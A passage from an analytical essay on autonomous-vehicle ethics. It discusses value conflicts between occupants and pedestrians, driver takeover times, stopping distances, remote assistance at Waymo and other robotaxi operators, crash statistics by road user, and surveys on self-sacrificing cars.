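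In *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025) propose that developers look for such disagreements before a car goes on the road. Developers start with cautious assumptions about what each group values and model how the groups interact. They then search the model for situations where those values conflict, show these situations to the people concerned and revise the model. Consulting cyclists, for example, might reveal that a legal overtaking distance still feels threatening, or that spray from a wet road matters as much as the distance.

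The car would be allowed to act on an agreed ranking of values only in a defined set of situations. In any other situation, it would have to hand the decision to someone else. A conflict of values could then trigger a transfer of control, just as bad weather might, which connects the weighing of risk with flexible autonomy. This is still a design proposal, and a handover would help only if there was time for one.

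### Comparing different people's losses

Even a fair procedure for choosing weights assumes that one person's loss can be measured against another's. A formula can easily make that comparison without anyone defending it, as the supervisor's does. All three people's scores fall at the same rate of 0.2, so once the tolerances have run out, one more second of waiting lowers the driver's score by the same proportion as bringing the car one metre closer lowers the cyclist's. If the researchers had measured distance in feet and kept the rate at 0.2, a metre would have counted for more than three times as much as a second, even though nothing about the driver or the cyclist would have changed.

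Scores based on preferences have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues point out that how strongly someone prefers an outcome does not measure how much they would benefit from it. A driver who hates waiting may report a stronger preference than a cyclist who has got used to being frightened, even though the cyclist may have more to lose.

Physical injuries are easier to compare. A broken leg is much the same kind of loss for an occupant and a pedestrian, and doctors already grade injuries on common scales. This makes the planner's formula easier to defend than the supervisor's. But a common scale can conceal a moral judgment. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Because their scale measures only the chance of a serious injury, however, the planner treats the two as equal, scoring a crash that would certainly kill someone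 about the same as one that would certainly cause a serious but survivable injury.

Another problem is whether losses to different people can be added together. Ethical Valence Theory, in its original form, does not add up claims, because nobody experiences the total. A car following it would not let many minor injuries outweigh one person's death. The utilitarian rule in the later chapter does add up harms, so a car following that rule would sacrifice one person to prevent a large enough number of minor injuries.

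A system that does not add people's risks together still has to compare them. The argument for C is that both people face the same risk, which is true only if injuries to the occupant and the pedestrian would be about equally bad. If nobody could compare those injuries, the car could still reject the violent stop, since B and C are both safer for each person. But it would have no basis for choosing among A, B and C, because any switch from one to another makes somebody worse off.

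## Whether people can use the control they are given

A car with no basis for choosing among A, B and C could hand the choice to a person, as Rakow and colleagues propose. This helps only if the person can understand the situation and act in time. It does little for someone who is still putting down a phone when the car reaches the pedestrian. The view that a responsible person should have the final say depends on the person's ability to respond far more than the other four views do. Ethics settings, negotiated defaults, public rules and risk formulas settle most of the decision before the car meets anyone, so they can still work if the occupant reacts slowly.

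### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers usually measure takeover time, the interval between a warning or visible hazard and the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. (The timed-handover model used an invented average of 5 seconds.) Nearly all participants were in driving simulators, and only five studies used a real car.

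The table gives the average effect of changing one condition within an experiment.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

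The first row looks odd, but it makes sense because drivers with extra time check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. Takeovers averaged 2.25 seconds when the situation was urgent and 3.95 seconds when it was not. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second warning and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second warning, so the longer warning still left drivers about 2 seconds more to spare. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

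Better warnings help drivers take over sooner. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a visual signal alone, although few studies had compared them. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, associates alerts with a 65% reduction in takeover time and head-up displays with a 15% reduction. Findings on traffic conflict. The review of 51 studies links heavier traffic to faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were slower when they had to take other road users into account.

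Recent experiments mostly vary the warning time and what the driver is doing when the warning comes. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) analysed data from 37 people who had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) used warnings of 4 to 10 seconds before roadworks, and some participants were reading a book at the time. *When Context Dominates* (2026) is closer to the encounter between occupant and pedestrian, because one of its two hazards is a pedestrian who appears unexpectedly.

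Some features of these experiments make drivers look faster than they would be on the road. For *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), researchers in Delft had each participant do nine takeovers. The request came 30 to 60 seconds into each session, 7 seconds before a collision, and participants were told to take over immediately. A commuter who has been reading for 40 minutes has had no such preparation. Most of the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled also tested the same people repeatedly, and their averages left out anyone who never responded. But people may also be slower in a simulator because they are in no danger. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), times in real cars can differ substantially from simulator times. The average of 2.72 seconds is therefore a rough guide, and designers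 should worry more about the slowest drivers than the average one.

### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

To take over from an automated car, a driver has to notice the warning, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose a response, and move hands and feet into position. Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes or steers, even if the driver has not yet understood the situation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the speed of takeovers and not their quality. They also acknowledge that several studies found fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering, when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload.

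There is no equally good figure for understanding. The nearest substitutes are estimates of how much warning a driver needs to take over well. One review of 11 experiments, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, concluded that less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. Another, of 17 experiments, concluded that 10 seconds was adequate. Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022) reports that the system gave drivers up to 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request and made an emergency stop if they did not.

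Even these estimates may be too low for an ethical choice. In the most complex situations in the pooled studies, drivers had to decide whether to brake or steer around an obstacle. To choose between A and B, a driver would also have to judge how each manoeuvre divides the danger and decide whose safety should come first.

### Stopping for a pedestrian

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi going 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had crossed quickly between queued cars near her school. She had minor injuries, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The car's speed is a starting point for comparing how long a person takes to respond with how much time is available.

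The distance a car needs to stop is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 17 mph, v is 7.6 metres per second. With firm braking at an assumed 7 m/s², the braking itself takes 7.6² / 14, or about 4.1 metres. A driver who needs 2.25 seconds, the average for urgent takeovers, travels another 7.6 × 2.25 = 17.1 metres first, for a total of 21.2 metres. The half-second for software in the table is also an assumption.

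| Time before braking starts | At 17 mph (27 km/h) | At 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (software) | 7.9 m | 20.7 m |
| 2.25 s (average urgent takeover) | 21.2 m | 45.0 m |
| 7 s (minimum warning for a distracted driver) | 57.3 m | 111.0 m |

If someone steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, the car will reach them in 1.8 seconds unless it slows down. The software could stop the car with about 4 metres to spare. The average driver, urgently asked to take over, would not touch the controls within those 1.8 seconds.

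Constant attention would not always be enough either. Education Week (2026) quotes a company statement that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl in Santa Monica at about 14 mph. With the same braking as in the table, that driver would have started to slow only 1.3 metres before impact. The company has an interest in the comparison, but the result is plausible for a child who emerges from between parked or queued cars.

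A sensible Level 3 system would not wait for the driver in such a case. Drive Pilot, for example, braked or swerved within its lane by itself when something unexpected happened. Takeover requests are better suited to limits that the car can detect well ahead, such as the end of an approved stretch of motorway. A person in the car can realistically choose between manoeuvres only when the encounter develops slowly or the car can stop before asking for a decision.

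### Watching a system that rarely fails

One answer is to keep the driver watching, as Level 2 requires, so that they already have some idea of the traffic when they take over. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, an otherwise typical takeover took 1.62 seconds at Level 2 and 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above.

That half-second advantage depends on whether drivers watch. People who supervise a reliable system tend to check it less and less because checking almost never reveals a problem, a tendency psychologists call complacency. In the experiments, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 18 metres. Closed eyes added nearly as much. The pooled results do not show how often ordinary drivers stop watching, which matters just as much for safety as the length of the delay.

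Supervisors also lose practice. Drivers took over one second faster the second time, so someone who has to take over only twice a year may respond like a beginner each time. Because this effect appeared within single experiments, it doesn't show whether years of automated driving would erode steering skills or the ability to spot hazards. Zhang and colleagues recommend training drivers to take over and prohibiting handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent. More reliable software makes both problems worse, since the driver has less reason to watch and fewer chances to practise.

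### The retreat from Level 3

BMW and Mercedes-Benz have pulled back from Level 3 driving automation, as expected. Mercedes's new S-Class and EQS launched this year without Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW had charged €6,000 for a system that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. Its replacement costs €1,450 and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h as long as the driver keeps watching the road (TechRider's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*). The car can change lanes itself once the driver confirms with a glance.

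The companies' stated reasons are mostly commercial. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, S&P Global reported. Mercedes's chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, has conceded that Drive Pilot came too early and that its narrow operating conditions gave customers too little benefit. The American version cost $2,500 a year and worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*).

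Auto.cz reports that Mercedes is working on a new Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h, and that its head of driver assistance said in June that the company was not giving up on the idea. Hindustan Times' *Mercedes-Benz backs away from Level 3 autonomy, focuses on Level 2++ tech* therefore seems to go too far in describing a plan to skip Level 3 altogether.

The trade-site article *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy*, from Fleetpoint, also lists the difficulty of a safe handover as a reason for the pause. This may well have influenced the engineers, but neither company has publicly blamed it, so the pause is weak evidence that drivers can't take over safely. In practice, drivers must again supervise the car constantly. The United Nations rules for advanced Level 2 systems require the car to monitor the driver continuously, which should catch some lapses of attention.

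### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A robotaxi has no driver, so its software sends questions to remote staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its agents answer specific questions from the driving system, which can accept or reject their advice, and that they do not watch the cars continuously. In February about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

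About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Some of the American staff could move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo told Congress that they had never done so outside training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, but only as a last resort.

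These details came out because Senator Edward Markey questioned seven American companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). Tesla called the figure a trade secret. Engineering professor Missy Cummings suspects that companies keep quiet because the numbers would show how limited their systems are (Futurism, *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*).

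The report from Markey's office emphasizes one-way network delays, which averaged between 100 and 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. A car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. That matters for remote driving, but when staff only give advice, they take longer than that to read and answer a question. etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp* reports that a typical exchange at Waymo lasts a few seconds, and that the car usually solves the problem before anyone replies. Remote staff therefore cannot usefully influence how the car responds to a sudden encounter with a pedestrian.

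They can also make mistakes when they do have time. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car queried an agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", which led the car to pass the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt. All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. The agent seems likely to have had an American driving licence, given that they worked in Michigan, although Markey's office suggests they may not have.

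Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while remote operators were driving. In July 2025 an operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. Two crashes are too few to establish a rate, especially since Tesla won't disclose how often its staff take over.

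Another weakness is that many cars may need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to proceed. They handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. A car that loses its connection can't get remote help.

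In a hypothetical case, 70 agents who each take 10 seconds per question can answer 7 questions a second. If 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits more than two minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a university research centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who treat each car separately may struggle to clear the jam.

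### Control in advance

Defenders of human control can accept nearly all of this and still argue that people should exercise control in advance, by deciding where a car may go, how fast it may travel and what it should do when nobody responds. Deciding in advance gives people time to consult others and change their minds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions allow for this kind of control.

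The stopping distances support the reply. A rule that slows a car from 50 km/h to 17 mph shortens the software's stopping distance from 20.7 to 7.9 metres, which is a larger reduction than any last-second human decision could achieve. In Santa Monica, the girl was crossing about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If the zone had extended past that point and the car had obeyed the limit, its stopping distance could have been about 1.4 metres shorter, under the same assumptions. Mercedes used another kind of advance control when it first restricted Drive Pilot to slow motorway traffic, where drivers rarely meet pedestrians.

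Companies and regulators can also change the rules for a whole fleet at once. After the power cut, Waymo announced a software update to help its cars cope with similar failures (Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025)). In November 2026 California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three of the cars drove into an active construction zone on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them.

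The same cases show how slow and imperfect this control can be. The California authorities knew of a similar incident in May, almost six months before the ban. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles after several had passed stopped school buses. The Austin incident happened a month later. A new software rule did not prevent it, because the car could still refer the question to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

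This evidence also concerns limits that make nearly everyone safer but cause some delay. Choosing between A and B in advance is harder, because protecting one person puts another in more danger. Advance control may also weaken the sense of responsibility that was supposed to justify it, as it seems to have done for the health professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study. Some occupants will soon have only advance control. In July 2026 American regulators began removing obstacles to robotaxis without steering wheels, and the brake pedal may be removed next (ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026)).

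## How often occupant and pedestrian safety conflict

If a car has no steering wheel or brake pedal, somebody must decide before the journey begins whether it should put its occupants' safety or a pedestrian's first when the two conflict. Some engineers expect that decision to matter very little, because a well-designed car should almost never have to choose whom to harm.

### The claim that good design removes the dilemma

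Debates about such choices often start from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, calls the self-driving version a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). He thinks a self-driving car should in theory never reach a point where it can't prevent the crash. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) quotes a similar view from Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, who said his team had never met such a case in its millions of miles of driving.

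The best argument for this view is that a car can always stop safely if it never drives faster than its view of the road allows, but that can mean driving very slowly. If a child might run out from between parked cars 5 metres ahead, a car with the half-second delay and firm braking assumed in the earlier stopping distances could stop in time only at 20 km/h or less. Few cities would accept that speed on every street with parked cars, so designers accept some risk to keep traffic moving. The robotaxi that hit a girl in Santa Monica was doing 27 km/h. Waymo says that a fleet of its size regularly encounters pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars.

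Twohig's claim is therefore too strong if it means that a car will never face an unavoidable crash. The weaker claim that a car will rarely have to choose between victims is more plausible. In Santa Monica, hard braking was the obvious response whether the priority was protecting occupants or pedestrians.

### Why braking in lane is usually best

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*, argues that if a well-maintained car will hit something whether or not it swerves while braking, and no other vehicle is involved, it should nearly always brake hard in a straight line.

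Braking and turning share a tyre's limited grip. As a standard approximation, a car that can manage g in total and uses s to turn has √(g² − s²) left for braking. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h starts to brake 12 metres from a pedestrian, and its tyres can provide 7 m/s². If it brakes in a straight line, it slows to about 18 km/h before it hits the pedestrian. If it uses 5 m/s² to swerve, it has only 4.9 m/s² left for braking, and after 12 metres it is still doing about 31 km/h when it hits whatever is at the side.

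That difference greatly affects a pedestrian's risk of death. According to research that Davnall cites, the risk at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h. Swerving is dangerous for occupants too, because a car that spins may take the impact on its side. At an impact speed of 30 mph, a driver's risk of death is about 3% in a frontal crash and 25% in a side impact. Braking in lane is therefore often best for both occupants and pedestrians, and in those cases their safety does not conflict.

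Davnall adds that a car can't get the information it would need to justify a swerve. It may be unable to count the people standing behind others, measure the grip on a verge or predict whether a pedestrian will jump into its new path.

Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, has published a different argument against swerving, based on the duty of care that road users owe one another. Under this argument, a car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. For example, it shouldn't avoid a bicycle by leaving its lane and hitting a car that was obeying the law. This rule protects bystanders well but gives less guidance when neither the occupant nor the pedestrian has done anything wrong, as when a lawfully parked van hides someone at a crossing.

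Hard braking can also bring occupant and pedestrian safety into conflict. If a lorry is following too closely, braking hard protects the pedestrian ahead but exposes the car's occupants to a crash from behind. Davnall still leans towards braking, since rear-end crashes usually happen at low relative speeds and modern cars protect people fairly well in them, but concedes that there is no easy answer.

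### Small risks over many journeys

Several philosophers agree that dramatic dilemmas are rare but think cars make ethical choices all the time. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whose argument Davnall summarises, point out that the outcome of a manoeuvre is never certain. Brookings' *The Folly of Trolleys* describes driving as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty, with no single moment of choice. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that ordinary situations, such as approaching a crossing with a poor view, deserve more attention than trolley cases because a fleet encounters them so often.

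On this view, the important choices are about speed, distance and caution. Davnall's argument doesn't settle them, because it applies only once a crash is imminent.

Suppose the three invented manoeuvres are positions in a lane beside a row of parked cars. A keeps well clear of oncoming traffic but passes close to the parked cars, where a pedestrian might step out. B is closer to the centre line, and C is between A and B. Suppose also that a car meets this situation once every 1,000 miles. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries, first to occupants and then to pedestrians.

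| Distance driven | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million miles (a small test fleet) | 0.003 and 0.018 | 0.012 and 0.003 | 0.009 and 0.009 |
| 271.3 million miles (Waymo's driverless total to June 2026) | 0.3 and 1.6 | 1.1 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.8 |
| 3.2 trillion miles (all American driving in 2022) | 3,200 and 19,200 | 12,800 and 3,200 | 9,600 and 9,600 |

A test team could drive for years without noticing any difference between A and B. But if every vehicle in the United States switched from A to B, 16,000 fewer pedestrians and 9,600 more occupants would suffer serious injuries each year. A different encounter rate would change all these totals in proportion. The psychologist Joshua Greene warned in 2016 that with millions of cars on the road, even improbable events become likely (Wiener Zeitung's *Fahrerloses Dilemma*).

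Slowing down is often the right choice because it makes everyone safer. But slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 77 seconds to every mile, and the occupants bear the delay while pedestrians get much of the benefit. This leaves a conflict between the occupants' time and pedestrians' safety, which cars face on almost every street.

### Robotaxi crashes by type of road user

Waymo publishes the most extensive figures on driverless cars. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

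| Injury crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclists | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcyclists | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

The last column is a standard 95% interval calculated from Waymo's crash counts. It treats the human figures as exact, but Waymo raised them to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, still nine times Waymo's count.

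Waymo gives no separate count of injured occupants. The nearest substitute is the rate of airbag deployments in the Waymo car, which was 0.05 per million miles, 95% lower than the rate of 1.06 for human drivers. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so empty cars don't distort this figure.

People in other vehicles seem to have gained less. Human drivers had 1.61 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and Waymo had 0.29. Excluding crashes in which an airbag deployed in the Waymo or the human driver's own car, the rates were 0.55 for human drivers and 0.24 for Waymo, a reduction of about 56%. This could happen even if the software doesn't favour its own passengers, because a car that runs into the back of another is more likely to set off its own front airbags, and robotaxis are usually the ones in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*,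 examined crashes from all American operators between 2021 and 2024 and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck.

An earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported that it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The reductions have persisted as the distance has grown almost fivefold.

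Independent figures are consistent with the overall crash results but are too sparse to confirm the results for pedestrians and cyclists. In *Rise of the machines*, a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. By that standard, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers.

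Only one of those crashes involved a pedestrian, and three involved cyclists. The pedestrian rate was 76% below the human rate, but the 95% interval runs from 97% lower to 69% higher. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to 269% higher. These results are compatible with the large reductions Waymo reports, but also with no improvement. Waymo's own data still cover too few miles to judge death rates.

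Many of the cars were also empty. Teoh and colleagues found nobody on board in 31 of 64 Waymo crashes, and Jang found no occupants in 52% of driverless crashes across all operators. In Jang's comparison of crash severity, someone was hurt in 14% of empty cars' crashes, 44% of occupied robotaxis' crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap between robotaxis and human drivers. An empty car has no occupant to protect, so its software could always put people outside first.

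The figures suggest that both occupants and pedestrians are safer with self-driving cars than with human drivers, and the strongest evidence comes from Waymo itself. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that demanding perfect machines leads to deaths because it delays safer cars (Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*). By the same reasoning, it would be a mistake to keep robotaxis off the road until everyone agrees on B or C, but someone still has to choose between them once the cars are on the road.

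### Why totals cannot show how a car settled a conflict

Injury rates could fall for both groups under any of the three manoeuvres. Suppose human drivers in the invented encounter imposed a risk of 10 in a million on occupants and 20 in a million on pedestrians. A would then cut the occupant's risk by 90% and the pedestrian's by 70%, B by 60% and 95%, and C by 70% and 85%. A company could truthfully advertise any of these as a large gain for everyone.

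There are also too few crashes to distinguish the effects of the two manoeuvres. In the calculation above, switching from A to B over all of Waymo's driverless miles would prevent about 1.4 pedestrian injuries. That change would be too small to detect, because a count of seven crashes is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 3 to 14.

Waymo's crash counts hide other details. For each crash, Waymo records the worst injury to anyone involved so that the results don't focus too much on its own passengers, but a single record can't show how harm was divided. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian and two cars behind it swerve into each other. The counts omit near misses too, although most conflicts probably end that way. An investigator would need to know which options the software evaluated and how much risk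 it assigned to each person under each option.

If cautious braking harms occupants, the harm would most likely appear in rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected from human drivers. The reduction for crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96%. Abrupt stops may therefore put Waymo's occupants at some risk, but the rate of rear-end crashes with injuries is still well below the human one. Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

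### Conflicts built into the car

In the two best-known cases of a robotaxi injuring a pedestrian, both mentioned by Teoh and colleagues, designers had made trade-offs between occupants and pedestrians in advance. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour, and relied on the human operator to step in. Braking for fewer false alarms makes the ride smoother and rear-end crashes less likely, but in this case it left the person crossing the road with less protection.

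In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Leaving the traffic lane after a crash usually protects everyone from a second collision, but the software applied that rule without detecting where the pedestrian was. The car failed mainly at perception and did not weigh an occupant's life against the pedestrian's.

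The size and shape of a car can affect how risk is divided between its occupants and other people, even when no software is involved. Under the formula that Geisslinger and colleagues use for changes in speed, if two 1,500 kg cars collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the speed of each changes by 50 km/h. If one of them weighs 2,500 kg instead, its speed changes by 37.5 km/h and the lighter car's by 62.5 km/h. If both weigh 2,500 kg, the change is again 50 km/h for each. Buyers who choose heavier cars for their own safety therefore face the same prisoner's dilemma as owners who choose selfish ethics settings.

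Extra vehicle weight makes little difference to a pedestrian, because any car is already far heavier than a person. At 50 km/h, adding 1,000 kg to a 1,500 kg car raises the pedestrian's change in speed by less than 1 km/h. The shape of the car's front matters more. Davnall notes that designers slope bonnets to lift a pedestrian and roll them out of the way. In a 2023 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of nearly 18,000 pedestrian crashes, vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with sloping bonnets no higher than 30 inches.

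A lower bonnet need not make a car lighter or weaken its crumple zone, so regulators could probably protect pedestrians this way without making occupants much less safe. A weight limit would be harder to agree on, because anyone who gave up a heavy car would be more vulnerable in a crash with one of the heavy cars still on the road.

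## What people accept and who is held responsible

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports surveys of 1,928 American residents about self-driving cars that must kill either their own passengers or pedestrians. Most participants approved of cars that minimise deaths, but they preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. People can similarly support a weight limit for cars but still buy a heavy car while their neighbours do.

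### Six surveys about sacrifice

The table gives the main result of each survey. All ratings are out of 100.

| Survey | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car kill one passenger or ten pedestrians? | 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Does the number of pedestrians matter? | 23% approved of the sacrifice if it saved one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
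| 3 | 259 | What if a relative is also in the car? | Participants still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying was 19 for a car that minimises deaths and 50 for one that protects its passengers |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different programs? | A program that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for the participant's own |
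| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below 50 in every version, even with ten lives at stake |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car if the government required the sacrifice? | The median likelihood was 21 with the rule and 59 without it |

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and it has the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma over ethics settings. A law could end the dilemma, but the last survey suggests that many people would refuse to buy a car that complied with it. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, slow sales might lead to more deaths than the law prevented.

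The surveys are a poor guide to an encounter between one occupant and one pedestrian. Support for sacrifice was strong only when it saved several people, and 23% approved when it saved one. The scenarios also made every death certain, whereas manoeuvres A, B and C distribute small risks. Participants received 25 cents each, and the questions concerned a product they could not buy. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that opinion might change as the public debate developed.

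### Later surveys and more realistic tests

Later surveys have confirmed people's approval of cars that minimise deaths more consistently than their reluctance to buy them. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the United Kingdom and 346 in Japan. Participants could choose a car that always saved pedestrians, always saved its occupants or saved the greater number. In the United Kingdom, 55% thought that all cars should save the greater number, and 46% would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, 55% thought that all cars should save pedestrians, and 57% would choose such a car for themselves. In both countries, the most popular setting for all cars was also the most popular choice for participants' own cars.

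Thinking about relatives changed the answers much more. When participants imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, the share who wanted it to save occupants rose from 23% to 57% in the United Kingdom and from 16% to 40% in Japan. When they imagined that the relative would often be on foot, half of the British participants and 74% of the Japanese wanted the car to save pedestrians. People seem to favour whoever they have in mind, whether occupant or pedestrian.

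The gap has appeared elsewhere, though. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a survey of 580 people in China, who would pay more for a car that saved its occupants but did not consider it morally better.

Realistic risks seem to make people more generous. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) had 1,807 people in Germany choose one of 99 positions for a self-driving car between two other vehicles. The middle position gave the lowest chance of a crash. Moving towards one vehicle made a crash with it more likely, and any crash would kill everyone in the two vehicles that collided.

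On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They accepted a higher chance of a crash to make the worst crash less likely, even when they imagined themselves inside the car. Each extra person in the fuller vehicle shifted the car by about 1.6 positions when participants imagined being on board and 2.2 when the car was empty, but the difference between these two figures could be due to chance. In a follow-up, 99 of 108 people correctly identified the middle as the safest place for the car, so most participants probably understood the risk they were taking.

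These results weaken the social dilemma but don't remove it. The shifts were small, the other road users were motorists or a cyclist, and the participants lost nothing by being generous. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the test with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes. A driving-simulator study of 40 people in Germany, which Takaguchi and colleagues also cite, found that people made more altruistic choices when they had a better chance of surviving.

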